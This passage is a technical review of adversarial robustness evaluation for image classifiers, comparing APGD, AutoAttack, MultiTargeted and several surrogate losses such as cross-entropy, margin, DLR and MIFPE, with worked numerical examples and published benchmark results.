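These effects are far larger than anything on the well-trained image networks, and the short run is a likely reason. Ten iterations leave little time to recover from a poor step size. The older attack that CAPGD replaced is an extreme case. Its schedule divides the step by ten at every iteration of a ten-iteration run, starting from a tenth of the budget:

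0.1ε + 0.01ε + 0.001ε + … ≈ 0.11ε.

If the gradients have unit length, the attack can cover only about a ninth of the budget. The attack lowered one phishing detector's accuracy from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%. The ablation shows that a bad step size can ruin a short attack, but it doesn't show that APGD's rule would beat a sensible fixed step or decay by a similar margin. With ten iterations, the rule is also close to a preset decay, because its checkpoints fall at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

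### Later comparisons

On recent robust networks, APGD has only a small advantage over PGD. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* compares the two attacks at 100 steps on 29 networks from the top of RobustBench. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy under APGD was lower by an average of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10, 0.06 on CIFAR-100 and 0.30 on ImageNet. With the margin loss, the median difference on ImageNet was 0.04 points. RobustBench already uses APGD to screen its entries, so the sample probably lacks networks with badly masked gradients, for which step size matters most.

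Doldo and colleagues go further and argue that PGD is often the stronger attack. They attacked seven CIFAR networks with one PGD run of up to 500 iterations and a step size of ε/4, and then with five APGD runs of 100 iterations each, using cross-entropy for both. PGD left lower robust accuracy on five of the seven networks, by 7 to 11.5 points on four of them.

Those four gaps look like the result of a fault in the set-up. Croce and Hein also tested one of the networks, where PGD with the same step left 61.86% and APGD left 61.47%. Doldo and colleagues report a similar 62.02% for PGD, but 69.35% for APGD, almost eight points higher than Croce and Hein's APGD figure. On the three networks without a large gap, APGD was stronger twice and PGD once, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

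They also object that Croce and Hein's PGD baseline was too weak because it wasted iterations on cycles. The criticism is fair, but their own restarts after each cycle gained at most 0.34 points. Such restarts could narrow APGD's typical lead but would not account for its larger gains.

### AutoAttack

Most testers meet APGD as part of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks with fixed settings:

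- APGD on cross-entropy, in a single run.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with one run for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

The gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

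AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original figure came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The adaptive step size explains only part of this success. By itself, APGD on cross-entropy beat the reported figure on 21 of the 49 networks, compared with 45 for APGD on the targeted DLR loss. Both attacks used the same step-size rule, though the targeted attack also had nine times as many runs. On one network, accuracy under attack was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the targeted loss.

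A network with discontinuous activations shows why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack. The two versions of APGD left it 39.99% and 32.34% accurate, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, and the full set of attacks reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein later gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. If that sample was representative, AutoAttack's result was more than ten percentage points too high.

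AutoAttack is also slow. In a timing test by Xie and colleagues on one ImageNet network, it took 22,328 seconds, while 100-step PGD took 766. Their own method, which combined targeted APGD with a two-stage attack they designed, gave robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 of their networks, in about a quarter of the time.

Researchers have also applied APGD in new areas. For example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD, a variant of APGD, to attack large models pretrained on tables. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) write in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that AutoAttack remains the common test for ordinary CIFAR classifiers.

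Habibi and colleagues' own network starts from random internal states, so they use AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. It averages 20 gradients at each point before APGD takes a step, and it leaves out FAB because FAB's examples lie so close to the class boundary that a little randomness undoes them. The network kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. They caution against comparing these figures directly with standard AutoAttack scores.

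Randomness can also interfere with the step-size rule. If noise dominates the changes in loss between iterations, the loss rises only about half the time. This is below the 75% threshold, so the step size halves at every checkpoint, even if the attack is making progress. Averaging the gradients does not prevent this unless the attack also averages the loss values it compares.

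## Cross-entropy, margin and ratio losses

Every PGD attack works by increasing a surrogate loss, so a poor loss can lead it away from misclassified images even if its optimizer and step sizes are well tuned. Cross-entropy can be highest at an image that the network still classifies correctly, and its gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Margin and ratio losses use the same logits but combine them differently.

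### The formulas and their gradients

For an image with correct class y, let z(i) be the logit of class i and p(i) its probability:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [ exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)) ],

where K is the number of classes. Let m be the wrong class with the highest logit, the leading rival. Four common losses are

Cross-entropy = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log[ exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)) ]

Margin = z(m) − z(y)

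DLR = ( z(m) − z(y) ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

Probability margin = p(m) − p(y).

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Croce and Hein introduced DLR. The more recent probability margin comes from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*.

The gradient of each loss with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The network determines the logit gradients, and the loss sets the weights:

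∇Cross-entropy = (p(y) − 1)·∇z(y) + sum over wrong classes of p(i)·∇z(i)

∇Margin = ∇z(m) − ∇z(y)

∇DLR = [ ∇z(m) − ∇z(y) + r·(∇z(y) − ∇z(t)) ] / ( z(y) − z(t) )

∇Probability margin = p(m)·∇z(m) − p(y)·∇z(y) + (p(y) − p(m)) · sum over all classes of p(i)·∇z(i).

While the network still classifies the input correctly, the DLR formula uses the ratio r = (z(y) − z(m)) / (z(y) − z(t)), where t is the class with the third-largest logit. This ratio lies between 0 and 1.

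Following the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct logit and raises every wrong logit in proportion to its probability. The margin gradient involves only the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. DLR also uses the third-largest logit, and the probability margin uses all the logits.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted class and all four losses unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number also leaves the predicted class unchanged, but only DLR keeps its value. The margin loss and its gradient are multiplied by that number, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. With cross-entropy and the probability margin, the multiplication also changes the relative weights of the logits in the gradient, so it can flip the signs of some gradient components.

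### The same logits multiplied by ten

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying the network's last layer by ten changes the logits to (20, 10, 0). The network still gives the same answer for every image, but the losses change as follows.

| Loss | Value at (2, 1, 0) | Value at (20, 10, 0) | Weights at (2, 1, 0) | Weights at (20, 10, 0) |
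|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | 0.000045 | −0.335, +0.245, +0.090 | −0.000045, +0.000045, +0.000000002 |
| Margin | −1 | −10 | −1, +1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25, +0.5, −0.25 | −0.025, +0.05, −0.025 |
| Probability margin | −0.421 | −0.9999 | −0.386, +0.348, +0.038 | −0.000091, +0.000091, +0.000000002 |

The weights in the last column apply to the new logits, whose gradients are ten times as large. This increase exactly offsets the smaller DLR weights, but the cross-entropy gradient still shrinks by a factor of several hundred.

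The multiplication also reduces the third class's weight under cross-entropy from 37% of the second class's weight to 0.0045%. The cross-entropy gradient therefore points in nearly the same direction as the margin loss gradient when logits are large, while following it raises the logits of all wrong classes almost equally when logits are very small.

When the two leading rivals are close together and far behind the correct class, a step along the DLR gradient mostly separates the rivals and hardly lowers the correct logit. With logits (5, 2, 1.9), for example, the gradient's weights are in the ratio −0.03 to +1 to −0.97. If the rivals tie exactly, DLR equals −1 however far ahead the correct class is. As the leading rival catches up with the correct class, r falls to zero and the DLR direction approaches that of the margin.

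### When the highest cross-entropy is a correct answer

Cross-entropy can be higher for a correct answer than for an error with as few as three classes, not just with ten as in the example of Robey and colleagues. If the first class is correct, the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) give a correct answer with a cross-entropy of 0.916, while (0.45, 0.55, 0) give an error with a cross-entropy of only 0.799. This is possible because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the answer depends on whether any other class has a higher probability.

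To separate errors from correct answers, a loss needs a threshold that every correct answer stays below and every error reaches. An attacker who finds the highest loss within the budget then finds an error whenever one exists. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, worked out the ranges for several losses, counting ties as errors:

- For an error, some rival is at least as probable as the correct class, so p(y) is at most 1/2 and cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69.
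- For a correct answer, p(y) is above 1/K, so cross-entropy is below log K. That is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.
- The margin and DLR losses are negative for every correct answer and zero or positive for every error.

With more than two classes, the cross-entropy values of correctly classified and misclassified inputs overlap. On ImageNet, a value between 0.69 and 6.91 could come from either. The probability margin, the margin and DLR all separate the two cases at zero.

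Robey and colleagues also give an example in which an attacker maximizes cross-entropy exactly but doesn't cause a misclassification, even though another allowed perturbation would. A linear classifier maps the input (x₁, x₂) to the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Adding (a, b) to the input changes the logits to (1 − b, −a, a).

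Maximising cross-entropy here means making (e^a + e^−a) · e^b as large as possible. Moving sideways raises one rival but lowers the other, so the first factor grows slowly. For small a, the sideways move adds about a²/2 to the logarithm of the product, but the budget forces b down by about a²/1.6, which subtracts more than was added. The maximum is therefore at (0, 0.8).

An attacker maximising the margin moves diagonally instead, which lowers the correct logit by 0.566 and raises one rival logit by the same amount. Together these changes exceed the initial gap of 1.

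| | Change (0, 0.8) | Change (0.566, 0.566) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| Margin | −0.2 | +0.131 |
| DLR | −1 | +0.116 |
| Probability margin | −0.069 | +0.056 |
| Answer | correct | wrong |

A cross-entropy attack that starts from the original input would fail even if it checked every point along its path, because it would move straight up from (0, −1) to (0, −0.2), and the classifier is correct everywhere on that line.

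This failure depends on the Euclidean budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.8, moving along one axis doesn't reduce how far the attack can move along the other, so the highest cross-entropy is at a corner such as (0.8, 0.8), where the classifier is wrong. The ranges still overlap under any norm, but how often this causes an attack to fail depends on the network and the budget.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for any network, if the largest margin over all allowed changes and all wrong classes is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. If the largest margin is negative, no adversarial example exists. PGD may stop at a lower local maximum, so this guarantee about the loss does not extend to the attack.

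A loss that separates errors from correct answers on each image can still rank networks wrongly when it is averaged over a test set. Suppose one network classifies all 100 test images correctly under attack, each by a margin of 0.1, so its average margin loss is −0.1. A second network is wrong on 90 images by 0.1 and right on the other ten by 10. Its average loss is lower, at −0.91, so it ranks as more robust. Le and colleagues prove that the only losses that always rank networks by robust accuracy are positive multiples of the 0-1 error, plus an offset that depends only on the correct class. Testers should therefore use the surrogate loss to search for errors, then measure robustness by counting the errors.

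### Confident networks and zero gradients

Cross-entropy can also fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit by 200, each wrong class has a probability of at most about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. It also stores p(y) as exactly 1, so every weight in the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero and the attack step changes no pixels.

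In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) report that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes once the gap between the correct logit and its rivals exceeds 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. Part of the gradient can vanish sooner. In a standard 32-bit implementation, the correct class's probability p(y) rounds to 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, so the gradient still raises the rivals' logits but no longer lowers the correct one.

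The margin and DLR losses avoid this problem because they contain no exponentials. The probability margin still has it, because all its weights also become zero at a gap of 200.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions, and ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy each time. Without the division, almost every gradient value was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

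The error is large. The network's accuracy on unmodified images is 81.30%, and APGD on cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.67%, whereas AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Yu and Xu found that the gap between the same network's two largest logits was typically in the thousands. Gaps this large would still cause the error in 64-bit arithmetic, but dividing the logits by 1,000 reduces a gap of 5,000 to a harmless 5.

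This can happen unintentionally. Scaling up the logits of a network that already classifies correctly lowers its training loss, so ordinary training can favour large logits. A designer could also enlarge the logits deliberately to make a weak network look robust, by multiplying the last layer by a large constant.

### Rescaling the logits during the attack

Yu and Xu turned the division into a loss function, which they call MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It is the cross-entropy of rescaled logits:

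MIFPE = Cross-entropy( T · z / Δ ),

where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits at the current point. The attack recalculates Δ at every iteration but treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yu and Xu set T to about 1, so the largest rescaled logit is always about 1 ahead of the next.

The logits (200, 0, −100) rescale to (1, 0, −0.5), which gives weights of −0.371, +0.231 and +0.140, whereas ordinary cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic gives three zeros. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies Δ by the same constant, so MIFPE, like DLR, does not depend on the scale of the logits.

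On the network with the huge logits, a single FGSM step left accuracy at 79.83% with cross-entropy and 49.76% with MIFPE.

Yu and Xu compared MIFPE with the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses in 40 tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Each attack used 100 iterations, momentum and a step size that fell linearly from twice the budget. MIFPE reduced accuracy the most in every test. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of about 8/255. Its last column gives the lowest figure listed on RobustBench. TRADES and hypersphere embedding are variants of adversarial training.

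| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

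On the first network, the whole improvement comes from avoiding zero gradients, and the margin loss does as well as MIFPE. On the others, MIFPE also beats the margin and DLR losses, which don't have the zero-gradient problem. Across the 19 CIFAR-10 networks under the L-infinity norm, MIFPE's median lead over the best of the other three losses was 0.80 points.

Yu and Xu also varied the optimizer and schedule on the TRADES network. Plain PGD left 55.46% accuracy with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE. Adding momentum and a falling step size lowered these to 55.21% and 53.22%. On this network, changing the loss lowered accuracy by about two points, while momentum and the falling step size together lowered it by at most 0.25 points.

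### Is rounding really the cause?

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's wider advantage to rounding errors, which they say weaken cross-entropy even when no value becomes zero. To test this, they attacked the TRADES network repeatedly, holding the rescaled gap T at a different fixed value throughout each attack. The network's accuracy was lowest when T was around 1. In a separate two-class calculation with 16-bit numbers, the relative error of the gradient was also smallest when T was around 1.

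But Yu and Xu found much the same pattern in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, except for the point where the gradient vanished altogether. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. The result also suggests that rounding is not the main cause of the weakness. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so if they were the main cause, higher precision should have removed most of it.

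More likely, T changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes. A large T concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class, while a small T spreads it over all of them. This effect would be the same at any numerical precision. It would also explain why cross-entropy did poorly on the hypersphere-embedding network, whose logit gaps were below 1. Those gaps are far too small to make the gradient vanish, but they make cross-entropy spread its weight widely.

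Another of Yu and Xu's experiments fits either explanation. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the cross-entropy attack quickly reduced the correct class's lead to near zero, but the lead then stayed slightly positive. Yu and Xu attribute this to rounding errors near the class boundary. An attack that raises the scores of several other classes at once, without any of them overtaking the correct class, would produce the same pattern.

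They also argue that the margin and DLR losses are weaker because these losses discard most of the logits. To test this, they scaled the logits so that only a chosen number had nonzero weights, and found that the attack grew stronger as that number increased. But including more logits this way requires a smaller scale, which also changes the gap between the leading classes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of logits from that of their scale.

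### Older and newer networks compared

The margin and DLR losses gave similar average results on the 43 networks that Croce and Hein used to test APGD. But on individual networks, across all versions of PGD and APGD, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Croce and Hein therefore consider DLR the more stable choice.

The third logit must cause these gaps, either by changing the direction of the steps or by changing which point APGD treats as the best so far. The scale of the logits cannot cause them, because it does not affect the signs of the margin's gradient.

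The choice of loss matters less under the L2 norm, where Croce and Hein found only marginal differences. In Yu and Xu's seven L2 tests, MIFPE beat the best of the other three losses by 0.06 to 0.79 points.

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 29 newer networks, adding the probability margin. With 100-step PGD or APGD, the probability margin left every network with lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin or DLR did, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. They also ran MIFPE but reported it in a separate table comparing whole attacks. The next table combines the PGD results for five networks.

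| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% | 71.25% | 71.10% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.98% | 37.20% | 36.72% | 36.03% | 35.42% | 35.04% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% | 56.69% | 56.42% |
| ConvNeXt-S+CS, ImageNet | 52.69% | 52.72% | 51.94% | 50.38% | 49.98% | 49.65% |
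| Mixing, ImageNet | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% | 62.53% | 58.31% |

Under PGD, the margin loss beat DLR on 28 of the 29 newer networks, reversing its worst results on the older ones. DLR's advantage on the older networks evidently came from a few on which the margin loss failed badly, and the newer sample probably contains few such networks.

Cross-entropy did better on ImageNet than its reputation suggests. Under PGD, it beat DLR on eight of the 11 networks, though by no more than 0.75 points, and narrowly beat the margin loss on three. Its advantage over DLR may be partly because DLR behaves oddly when the second and third logits are close together, which is more likely with a thousand classes. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Relying on cross-entropy is still risky, since it overestimated the Mixing network's robustness by more than nine points compared with AutoAttack.

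Under PGD, MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks, by 0.30 to 0.77 points, and 3.33 points weaker on the other, a Mixing network. Under APGD, MIFPE was stronger on 27 networks and weaker on the two Mixing networks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10. MIFPE is therefore the strongest single loss on most of these networks.

### The gradient argument for the probability margin

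Xie and colleagues explain the strength of the probability margin by splitting it into two familiar losses. One is ordinary cross-entropy, −log p(y), which an attacker raises to make the correct class less probable. The other is log p(m), which an attacker raises to make the leading rival more probable. Adding the two gives the ordinary margin:

−log p(y) + log p(m) = z(m) − z(y).

The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two parts with different weights:

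∇Probability margin = p(y) · ∇[ −log p(y) ] + p(m) · ∇[ log p(m) ].

The formula is correct, but it does not support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the probability margin is more effective than the ordinary margin because it has the advantages of both parts. The ordinary margin also combines both parts, and the formula does not show that unequal weights are better than equal ones. At the class boundary, where p(y) = p(m), the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction.

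The difference must therefore come from points further from the boundary. A wrong class other than the leading rival has weight p(i) under cross-entropy and p(i) · (p(y) − p(m)) under the probability margin. Relative to the leading rival, its weight under the probability margin equals its weight under cross-entropy multiplied by

d / (1 + d), where d = p(y) − p(m).

This factor is close to 1/2 when the network is very confident and falls to zero at the boundary, so the attack can raise the scores of several rival classes early and concentrate on the leading one near the boundary.

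The next table shows what share of its total upward weight each loss puts on the leading rival at two points of a four-class problem. Each list of probabilities starts with the correct class.

| Loss | (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.38, 0.11, 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50% | 63% |
| Probability margin | 78% | 99% |
| MIFPE with T = 1 | 48% | almost 100% |
| Margin | 100% | 100% |

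When the highest-scoring wrong class has almost reached the true class's score, cross-entropy still puts more than a third of its weight for raising wrong-class scores on the other wrong classes. The margin loss gives those classes no weight at any stage. The probability margin and MIFPE, the two strongest losses on most of the newer networks, both spread this weight more widely at the start and then narrow it. MIFPE's spread changes more between the start and the point where the two scores are almost level, which may be why it is usually the stronger of the two losses.

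The results on different datasets fit this explanation. Under PGD, the probability margin's average lead over the best of the three older losses grew with the number of classes, from 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 1.31 on ImageNet. The networks and budgets also differ between these datasets, so the trend is only suggestive. A direct test would run cross-entropy on the same network with a schedule that gradually concentrates its weight on the leading rival, without Δ or the probability margin.

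Attackers can also use a separate run for each wrong class, which avoids having to decide how to divide the weight among them, or alternate between losses within a run to widen the search.

### A two-class case from election systems

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. To check their settings, they ran APGD with an L-infinity budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so a working attack should succeed every time. With cross-entropy, APGD reduced five classifiers to 0% accuracy but left a sixth, the image transformer CaiT, at 1.7% even after extensive tuning.

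Kamal and colleagues then switched to DLR without its denominator, because the denominator needs a third logit and a network with two classes has only two. This version is the margin loss, and it reduced CaiT's accuracy to zero.

Wrong ordering cannot explain the failure of cross-entropy here. With two classes,

Cross-entropy = log( 1 + exp(Margin) ),

so the two losses rise and fall together. APGD's step-size rule only checks whether the loss has risen, so with exact arithmetic, the same starting point and the same settings, it would visit exactly the same points with either loss.

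The remaining explanations are limited numerical precision or some other difference between the two runs. A very confident classifier could produce zero gradients under cross-entropy, or loss values too close to zero for APGD to detect progress. Kamal and colleagues do not report the size of CaiT's logits, so the precision explanation is a guess. Dividing the logits by 10 or 100 and rerunning the cross-entropy attack with the same settings would test it.

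## Attacking one wrong class at a time

The margin loss separates errors from correct answers, but an attack that uses it can still miss an error. Each gradient step targets only the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. That class may be unable to overtake the correct one within the perturbation budget, while another wrong class could. Attackers can avoid this by targeting each wrong class in a separate run, though the compute required grows with the number of classes.

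### Two peaks in one dimension

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has a single input value and three classes. To put numbers to their example, suppose the input may change by δ, between −1 and 1, and class 0 is correct. The two wrong classes differ from it by

z(1) − z(0) = −0.6 + 0.5δ

z(2) − z(0) = −0.6 − 0.8δ.

Class 1 comes closest at δ = 1, where it is still 0.1 behind. Class 2 takes the lead when δ is below −0.75. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so it forms a V with its lowest point at δ = 0 and a peak at each end.

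The attack finds an error at δ = −1 if it starts to the left of zero, but climbs to δ = 1, where the network is correct, if it starts to the right. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two random starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If the attacker instead uses a separate run to raise each difference, the run on class 2 moves left from every start and always succeeds. A better optimizer or step size would not help the ordinary attack, because the gradient points toward δ = 1 everywhere to the right of zero.

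Cross-entropy has the same two peaks, but it depends on both wrong classes, which moves the lowest point to δ = 0.36. As a result, 68% of starts lead to the error, and at least one of two runs succeeds about 90% of the time.

In a more extreme example from Gowal and colleagues, the useful class leads in only a small part of the range, and two restarts succeed 25% of the time. Each run therefore succeeds about 13% of the time, so an attacker would need 21 runs for a 95% chance of finding the error.

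### MultiTargeted

Gowal and colleagues call their remedy MultiTargeted. Each run has a target class t, and its surrogate loss is the logit difference

L̂ = z(t) − z(y),

where y is the correct class. The target stays fixed throughout the run and changes at the next restart, until every wrong class has had a turn. The attacker can then repeat the cycle from new starting points. To save time, the attacker can also restrict the targets to the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

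The target class only guides the search. Any misclassification counts as a success, so a run aimed at "dog" also succeeds if the network predicts "horse".

### The guarantee for linear networks

Gowal and colleagues prove that, for C classes, MultiTargeted finds an optimal change in C − 1 runs if the allowed set is convex and the logits are linear functions of the image throughout it. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

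The proof starts with a single run. The difference between two linear logits is also linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no lower peaks where the attack could get stuck. A run with suitable steps therefore reaches the highest value from any starting point. Under an L-infinity budget, and ignoring the limits at black and white, that value is

d(t) + ε · (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|),

where d(t) is the logit difference on the original image and v is its gradient.

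The margin loss is the largest of the C − 1 logit differences, and the order of the two maximisations makes no difference:

max over images of [ max over t of (z(t) − z(y)) ] = max over t of [ max over images of (z(t) − z(y)) ].

The runs compute the right-hand side one target at a time, so the best result is the highest margin within the budget. Robey and colleagues showed that the sign of this margin indicates whether an error exists.

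Exchanging the two maximisations is valid for any network, but the proof fails for non-linear networks because a logit difference can have several peaks, and a targeted run may stop at a low one. A non-convex allowed set can cause the same problem even with a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues show a two-dimensional example in which the margin loss succeeds from more starting points than MultiTargeted, then reverse the result by moving the input slightly.

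They also argue that the guarantee carries over to a deep network if the set of logits that the attacker can reach is convex, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the correct logit is constant and the only wrong logit rises and falls several times as one pixel changes. The reachable logits form a straight line segment, which is convex, but an attack can still stop at any of the peaks. The theorem is unaffected, since it assumes linear logits.

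### A million random classifiers

To measure how often ordinary PGD misses an error that exists, Gowal and colleagues generated random linear classifiers with one input value. They drew all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the input to 0 and allowed perturbations of up to 1. Across a million trials with three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. MultiTargeted finds one in every such case, as the theorem guarantees.

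Ordinary PGD failed only when just one wrong class could overtake the correct one. It succeeded in 92.39% of those cases, and the two percentages imply that these cases made up about half of the total. When both wrong classes could overtake the correct one, PGD always succeeded, because either the input was misclassified at both ends of the range, or both classes rose towards the same end and the loss had only one peak.

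When the simulation included more classes, ordinary PGD again did worst when few of them could overtake the correct one. Robust networks tend to have few such classes, so this failure should matter most for the networks that testers care about. But the simulation has only one input dimension, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often PGD fails on images.

### The 2019 comparison on image networks

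Gowal and colleagues then compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on three networks that had public leaderboards at the time. They gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps per image, 180,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. The comparison favoured ordinary PGD, because they tuned it by grid search but ran MultiTargeted with fixed settings (Adam and a step decay). The last column of the table combines the results of all their attacks image by image.

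| Network | Best earlier attack | Ordinary PGD, tuned | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.44% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.42% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

MultiTargeted found 46 and 63 more errors than ordinary PGD among the 10,000 test images on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and 22 fewer on the MNIST network. These differences are small, but ordinary PGD was unlikely to close the gap on CIFAR-10, where its results stagnated as Gowal and colleagues added restarts. In a related test, targeting just the two leading wrong classes clearly beat ordinary PGD with the same computation on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks.

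MultiTargeted also changed a ranking on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues attacked two published versions of the same architecture, one with extra "denoise" blocks, at a budget of 16/255. The denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Earlier tests had shown that the denoising network was better at resisting attacks aimed at random classes. It therefore probably has fewer wrong classes that an attack can reach, which is when ordinary PGD does worst.

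The largest gap appears in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), which tests a 106-layer CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 61.10% under ordinary PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted used about nine times as much computation, because it ran 20 restarts of 200 steps for each class, while ordinary PGD ran 20 restarts in total. However, ordinary PGD did slightly worse with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps than with 20 restarts, despite using more computation than MultiTargeted. Extra computation alone therefore can't explain the gap of almost five points.

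*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports smaller gains. MultiTargeted with 20 steps per target left models with slightly lower accuracy than PGD did, for every training method tested on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The additional runs may account for some of that difference.

### Why MNIST was different

Dividing the runs among targets leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose the attack can reach only one of nine wrong classes. In nine runs, MultiTargeted tries that class once, while ordinary PGD has nine chances to find it. If each ordinary run succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of the nine succeeds with probability 37%, so the targeted run must succeed more than 37% of the time to do better. If each ordinary run succeeds 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 87%.

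In a linear network, the targeted run always succeeds. The more the logits curve, the more often the run stops at a poor local maximum, and the more extra starting points help. Gowal and colleagues use this to explain their results, arguing that robust CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear around each image, whereas the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is not.

To check this, they computed the gradient of each logit at 100 random points within the budget around a test image, made the gradients the rows of a matrix, and calculated its singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in different directions. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) at two points gives singular values of 7.07 and 0, while (3, 4) at one point and (4, −3) at the other give 5 and 5. A linear logit has the same gradient everywhere, so its matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The closer a network is to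 linear, the faster its singular values should fall from largest to smallest.

Averaged over ten test images, the values fell faster for the CIFAR-10 networks than for the MNIST networks. Among three MNIST networks, they fell fastest for the smallest, the only one on which MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD with equal computation. The table gives robust accuracy, with 1,000 steps in every run.

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
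|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With nine times as many runs, MultiTargeted roughly caught up with ordinary PGD on the two larger networks. This fits the explanation, because each target then had as many starting points as ordinary PGD had in total.

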